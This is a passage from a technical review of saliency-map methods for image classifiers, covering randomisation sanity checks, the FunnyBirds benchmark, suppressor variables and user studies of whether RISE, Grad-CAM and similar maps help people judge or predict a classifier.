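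Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive values as it works backwards through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation by those from Grad-CAM, did too. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that neither method can help find faults in a network.

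In the integrated gradients map of one photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The ranking of the pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But when the signs of the values were included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were randomised.

This happens because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a fill-in image, usually black. For a white digit on black, that difference is zero throughout the background. The map is zero there whatever the gradient is, so the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

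Convolutional layers can also produce outlines by themselves. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter across the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby responses are positive. In an even area, the same ones are positive around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at an edge because the pattern of positive responses changes there.

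A second test randomises the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random. Such an explanation can't show how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

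### Why perturbation methods pass, and what that leaves open

Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient methods, and defenders of perturbation methods argue that theirs don't have this problem. RISE generates its masks independently of the image and the network, and everything else in its formula comes from the classifier's scores. If a randomised network gives "dog" a score of 0.5 no matter which parts of the image are visible, RISE assigns 0.5 to all four regions of the two-dog image, so the map no longer shows where the dogs are.

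The argument works for RISE and occlusion, but less well for methods that make their masks in other ways. SISE and TIS build masks from the network's activations, which can follow the shapes in an image even when the weights are random. LIME's superpixels follow edges in the image, so its maps will contain those edges whatever the network has learned. Extremal Perturbations needs gradients, and in their own check, Fong and colleagues found that its masks stayed on the object until more than the last three layers were randomised.

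A method can also pass this test while producing useless or misleading maps. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. In the example of the black cat, RISE can wrongly highlight the sofa, but it would still pass because randomising the weights would change that map too.

A method can also fail the randomisation test even if it uses the network. Occlusion, for example, computes its maps from the network's scores, but its map for the two-dog image is blank. If the randomised network always returns 0.5, the new map is blank too, so the map hasn't changed and occlusion fails the test.

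The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and differed from the maps of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. One likely reason is that an outline of everything in a photograph of a single object is close to the correct map, whereas the correct map for an image with two objects highlights only one of them.

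*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new transformer called HiT, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed when the researchers randomised all the weights of a simple network, so the test did not distinguish between them.

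### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids fill-in values by drawing its images with a program. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, the program draws the same scene again without one. Many training images lack parts, so a bird without a beak is not an out-of-distribution input.

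The true importance of a part is the drop in the raw class score when the program removes it. For a saliency map, the importance of a part is the sum of the map's values inside it. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts both ways and calculate the rank correlation ρ for each image:

correctness = ½ + ½ × average ρ

A map that ranks the parts perfectly scores 1, and one with no relation to the truth scores about 0.5.

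A second score, completeness, measures whether the map marks the parts that matter and leaves out the rest. A third, contrastivity, measures whether the maps for two different species each highlight the parts that the bird shares with that species. The table gives the average of all three scores, followed by correctness alone.

| Method | Average, VGG16 | Average, ResNet50 | Average, ViT-B/16 | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 |
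|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

RISE's correctness of 0.79 on ViT-B/16, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58, was the highest of the study's 24 combinations of method and network. On ResNet50 the correlation was only 0.12, so RISE's scores gave almost no information about which parts mattered more. The ranking of the methods changed from one network to the next, and Nishankar and colleagues later found the same with photographs. Hesse and colleagues consider correctness a weakness of every method they tested.

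RISE did worse on completeness. When the program kept only the parts RISE had marked as important, ResNet50 gave the same answer for 75% of the birds, compared with 94% for integrated gradients. RISE also marked 37% of the parts and background objects that had no real effect on ResNet50's score, while integrated gradients marked 19%.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as RISE and Grad-CAM do badly here because the parts are small. The high background values in RISE maps may add to the problem, since a part counts as important if it contains more than a certain share of the map's total. In the RISE map of the two-dog image, each dog has 28% of the total and each background region has 22%, so only a threshold between 22% and 28% would separate the dogs from the background.

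LIME scored higher than RISE for completeness on all three networks, with 0.91, 0.86 and 0.90 against 0.79, 0.70 and 0.78. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's maps as yes-or-no masks, which can't rank parts, so LIME got zero for correctness and contrastivity. Its low average of about 0.3 therefore means little.

### Whose ground truth?

*FunnyBirds* measures the true importance of each part by removing one part at a time, as occlusion does. If the two dogs were parts of a bird, each would have a true importance of zero, and RISE would score lower for highlighting them.

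This could happen often with these birds. There are 54 combinations of tail and wings but only 50 species, so tail and wings alone should be enough to identify about 40% of the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that treating parts separately is a simplification, but one of their completeness checks accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) keep the same definition in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and reported significant limitations.

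The features that determine the label in the data can differ from the features that a particular model uses. A faithful map shows the features the model uses, which *FunnyBirds* measures by running the model on altered images. Many other benchmarks rely only on knowledge of how the data was made and on the assumption that the model learned to use it as intended.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so highlighting them can reasonably be counted as an error. It is less certain that a correct map should highlight the whole shape, because a network could recognise a triangle by one corner. A map that showed only that corner would be faithful to the network but incomplete when judged against the whole triangle.

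Even a background that contains no information about the class can influence a good classifier. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, and a background pixel contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good classifier uses both. The background pixel is called a suppressor variable. Hiding it changes the score, so a perturbation map will mark it even though it is uninformative by itself.

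*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses two datasets designed around suppressor variables, one with Tetris-like shapes in noise and the other with artificial lesions in brain scans. The "false-positive attributions" in its title are marks on suppressors. That label makes sense for a doctor who wants to find the lesion, but an engineer who wants to know what the network responds to would count the same marks as correct.

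### Spurious cues and abnormal models

In practice, people want to know whether a map would reveal a fault that nobody planted. Adebayo and colleagues' *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether attribution methods help people find faults in a classifier, including reliance on spurious cues. Denain and Steinhardt studied abnormal models in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) and stated in the subtitle that transparency methods "struggle to detect anomalous behavior". *EIS IV* groups these two studies with a third and concludes that some attribution methods usually fail to predict how a network will respond, while others succeed only occasionally.

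These results may not apply to all perturbation methods. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no earlier debugging study had tested occlusion, which did best on their triggers.

*Explanation Alignment* reports more encouraging results from experiments on nearly 200 image classifiers and several saliency methods. The tasks used handwritten digits, celebrity faces and ImageNet photographs. The measure it proposes identified spurious correlations automatically and detected differences in behaviour between nearly identical models.

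A more basic objection from Casper and colleagues is that a map can reveal a trigger only in an image that contains it. To discover that a smiley face triggers the answer "bullfrog", a user would already need images in which the two occur together, and could then find the pattern by looking through those images without any maps. *EIS IV* adds that nobody seems to have compared attribution maps with this simpler approach.

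The objection is strong for a hidden trigger, which may not appear in any available data. It is weaker for cues that are common but easy to overlook. For example, an iGOS++ map highlighted printed characters on chest X-rays, which gave the researchers a reason to test them.

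## Whether the maps help people judge a classifier

Even a faithful map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it, and researchers seldom check whether they do. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites a survey in which 97% of recent articles said that explanations serve users, but most reported no user study.

### Accepting or rejecting the classifier's label

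Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's most probable label and its probability. One group of 161 judged labels for ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the other 159 judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person gave 30 answers that counted towards the results.

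One group of participants saw only the probability. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third also saw an Extremal Perturbations map, which combined the best regions of four sizes from 2.5% to 20% of the image. A fourth group saw a map from a network unrelated to the classifier, which marks the most eye-catching object in any photograph. The fifth saw three training photographs of the predicted class, chosen for their similarity to the test photograph.

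For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network labelled correctly, 150 that it mislabelled and 150 adversarial images, which it also mislabelled. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all of them.

| Shown with the probability | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbations map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
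| map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so maps of the classifier's evidence were not clearly better than maps that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbations maps did significantly worse than people shown no explanation, and so did people shown similar photographs. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's average on dogs.

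Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the full datasets. A rule that accepts an ImageNet label if its probability is at least 0.55 was then right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the probability scored 84.79%, and the best group with maps scored 88.77%. The maps seem to help, but people with the unrelated maps also beat the rule by at least about six points, so some of the gain may come from having any map that points to the object.

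On ordinary dog photographs, people who had the probability alone or any of the maps did worse than the corresponding rule (81.14%). Seeing similar photographs raised their accuracy to 82.88%, although it had lowered accuracy in the full test. This is probably because the network labels about 71% of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, so anything that makes people more willing to agree with it raises their score.

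With Extremal Perturbations maps, participants also accepted more of the classifier's labels on the unweighted set of ordinary dog photographs (73.3%, compared with 66.7% without a map). They accepted slightly more of the correct labels (79.0% against 75.1%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (32.5% against 41.7%). Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the dog's whole face, which made wrong labels persuasive. In one photograph, the network mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, and a highlighted face looks like good evidence for either breed.

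The maps may have helped people notice the more obvious mistakes. When the network mislabelled an ImageNet photograph with low confidence, people who saw Extremal Perturbations maps rejected the label 86.4% of the time, compared with 78.6% for people without a map. Each figure comes from only about 100 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Choosing between four explanations

An explanation is easy to agree with when there is nothing to compare it with, so *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used two tasks, one with a single explanation and one with four. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs. They did not test perturbation maps,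 although one of the researchers was Ruth Fong, who led the work on Extremal Perturbations.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to believe wrong predictions confirmation bias, and it matches the result with the dogs.

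In the second task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM, they chose the right bird 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they answered correctly for 53.6% of wrong predictions. The maps therefore contained some information about the network's choice but almost none about whether it was right. A faithful map can have this limitation because the evidence behind a wrong answer may look reasonable.

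Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9% in high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which can vary greatly from person to person. This objection mainly concerns the two prototype methods and hardly applies to the second task, where participants chose one of four classes.

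### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn how a classifier behaves. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and one type of map, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 240 for each of three tasks. Of the six methods tested, only occlusion was a perturbation method.

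The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no maps. Values above 1 mean that the maps helped.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had seen occlusion maps predicted 78.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Occlusion, a perturbation method, clearly helped people here, and the unrelated maps gave no such benefit.

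Occlusion did not produce a statistically significant improvement on the leaves, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did. No method helped with the foxes, two kinds that a standard ResNet50 often confuses.

The maps were least useful for telling similar animals apart, as Nguyen and colleagues also found. The results show that the task matters, because a map can help someone discover that a classifier relies on snow without helping them decide whether a particular label is correct.

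### A survey with RISE maps

In a more recent study, Stefanowski reports on Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis survey, which included RISE. The 148 respondents were students and research staff with varying experience of AI. They looked at photographs of familiar animals with up to six maps each and chose up to two maps as the best, without knowing which method had produced each one.

ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. ACE looks for recurring visual concepts in the data. Frackowiak had redrawn all the maps in one style after the different formats confused people in a pilot study.

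The survey measured preference, so it does not show that RISE was less faithful or less useful. Respondents also said which parts of each animal were important for recognising it, and their choices of map correlated strongly with some of these parts. For example, ACE's score was linked to the elephant's trunk, and ProtoPNet's to the stripes of tigers and zebras. People may have chosen maps that matched how they would recognise the animal themselves. ProtoPNet is itself a classifier with built-in explanations, so its maps probably explained a different network from the one RISE explained.

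### Automatic scores are poor guides to usefulness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether maps with better localization scores led to better decisions. They scored the maps with the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a box around the object, on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. For Extremal Perturbations, every correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation for any method was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

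These correlations would probably be low even if good localization helped somewhat. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for one photograph was usually 0, 50 or 100%, which is very noisy. All of the network's labels were also correct, so the test measures only whether a well-placed map makes people accept a correct label.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the localization scores of Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the predictions. Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. The deletion test has other faults, but it also measures something different from what a person can learn from a map.

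### Where, but not what

Colin and colleagues argue that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not which feature of that part mattered. If a map highlights a dog's head, the classifier may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the eyes. All three explanations fit the map but lead to different predictions about the next photograph. With the huskies and wolves, the location was almost enough, because someone who saw the background highlighted could easily notice the snow.

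To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and on the foxes similarity was high for every method. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, such as the network used and how clear the task's rule was.

RISE and Extremal Perturbations hide every property of a region at once, so a drop in the score cannot show which property mattered. A more faithful map would have the same limitation. MC-RISE, the variant with a separate map for each colour, provides some of that information. People can also change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the eyes without changing their shape, and run the classifier again.

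In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to show what evidence a classifier uses. Their method finds a few internal features whose contributions are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image to find which parts activate each feature. Comparing these parts across many images can reveal a recurring pattern, such as a particular kind of ear. In a study with 465 participants, modelled on the one by Colin and colleagues, people predicted a classifier's answers significantly better with this method than with two earlier concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on two of three tasks.

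On the foxes, however, people with no explanation did best. They already predicted 84 to 89% of the answers, so an explanation could not have helped much. The study therefore does not show whether information about the "what" would have helped in the case that led Colin and colleagues to their argument.

### Questions that a single map leaves open

The meaning of a highlighted region also depends on what the user wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies users' questions in two ways. A question can be about one answer alone ("why husky?") or in contrast to another ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It can also concern a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). Fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not explain why the classifier chose dog over cat. An ordinary map addresses only "why husky?", and someone with a different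 question can easily misread it.

Suppose showing a dog's muzzle raises the raw scores for "husky" and "malamute" by 3 each, while showing its eyes raises "husky" by 1 and leaves "malamute" unchanged. The "husky" map ranks the muzzle first, although the muzzle doesn't help distinguish the two breeds. A map of the difference between the two scores highlights only the eyes.

RISE can map the difference between the "husky" and "malamute" scores without running the classifier again, by subtracting its "malamute" map from its "husky" map. Extremal Perturbations would need a new search with that difference as its target score. Neither map would show whether the colour or the shape of the eyes mattered.

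Elisha and colleagues propose four scores for maps that answer such questions. Each score blacks out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, in the map's order, and takes the area under a curve. To explain why the classifier chose class A over the runner-up B, the test hides the pixels that favour B and plots

probability of A − probability of B

For a group question such as "why car?", it plots the average drop in probability over all the classes in the group. The other two scores combine drops for the chosen class or group with rises for its rivals.

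The tests covered gradient, attention and other methods on four networks and three datasets, but not RISE or Extremal Perturbations. Of the methods tested, Score-CAM was the closest to those two. These are the results for ResNet50 on photographs from PASCAL VOC. Higher scores are better.

| Question | IIA | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this class and not the runner-up? | 25.45 | 22.79 | 22.16 | 13.76 |
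| Why this class and not others in its group? | 5.23 | 4.65 | 4.39 | 2.79 |
| Why this group? | 46.48 | 42.14 | 40.12 | 27.59 |
| Why this group and not another? | 36.35 | 32.97 | 32.03 | 23.22 |

IIA, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four questions. Three of the four researchers had also helped develop it. The researchers conclude from the higher scores in the third and fourth rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the rows measure different quantities and cannot be compared in this way. The scale is also unclear. The 46.48 in the third row cannot be an average drop in per cent, because each group has at least five classes and their probabilities add up to at most 1, which limits the average drop to 20 per cent.

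The experiment also does not show how much an ordinary map misses, because Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to each question and did not include ordinary maps for comparison. Their taxonomy gives good reason to state which question a map answers, but they did not test whether people understood the adapted maps better or measure how much stating the question helps users.

### What a developer can do with a map

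People in these studies gave answers after looking at maps but could not experiment with the classifier. A developer who sees a highlighted background can test whether the classifier relies on it. Stefanowski describes networks that were trained on photographs of faces and often misclassified people wearing neckties as not smiling. In that dataset, neckties were strongly correlated with gender. The developers examined the problem with saliency maps, then applied several methods for removing an unwanted concept from a trained network. With most of these methods, the maps showed less focus on the bias and measures of fairness improved.

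These maps came from a backpropagation method, so the example is stronger evidence for saliency maps in general than for perturbation maps. Comparing error rates for people with and without neckties would have revealed the same fault, but someone would first have had to think of checking neckties.

Developers use RISE for similar checks. *TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting red palm mites, flags images in which RISE consistently highlights the background. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparing RISE maps with those from occlusion or integrated gradients. It also recommends comparing them with regions marked by experts, which tests the network as well as the map.

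Expertise alone may not make the maps more useful. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers, split into two groups, who averaged 68.0% with Grad-CAM maps and 76.7% with similar training photographs. The groups had only five and six people, neither used Extremal Perturbations, and no group worked without explanations. Like the other participants, the researchers had to judge each label without running the classifier again. A developer who suspected that the husky classifier relied on snow could test this by pasting the same animals onto snow and grass and counting how often the prediction changed.
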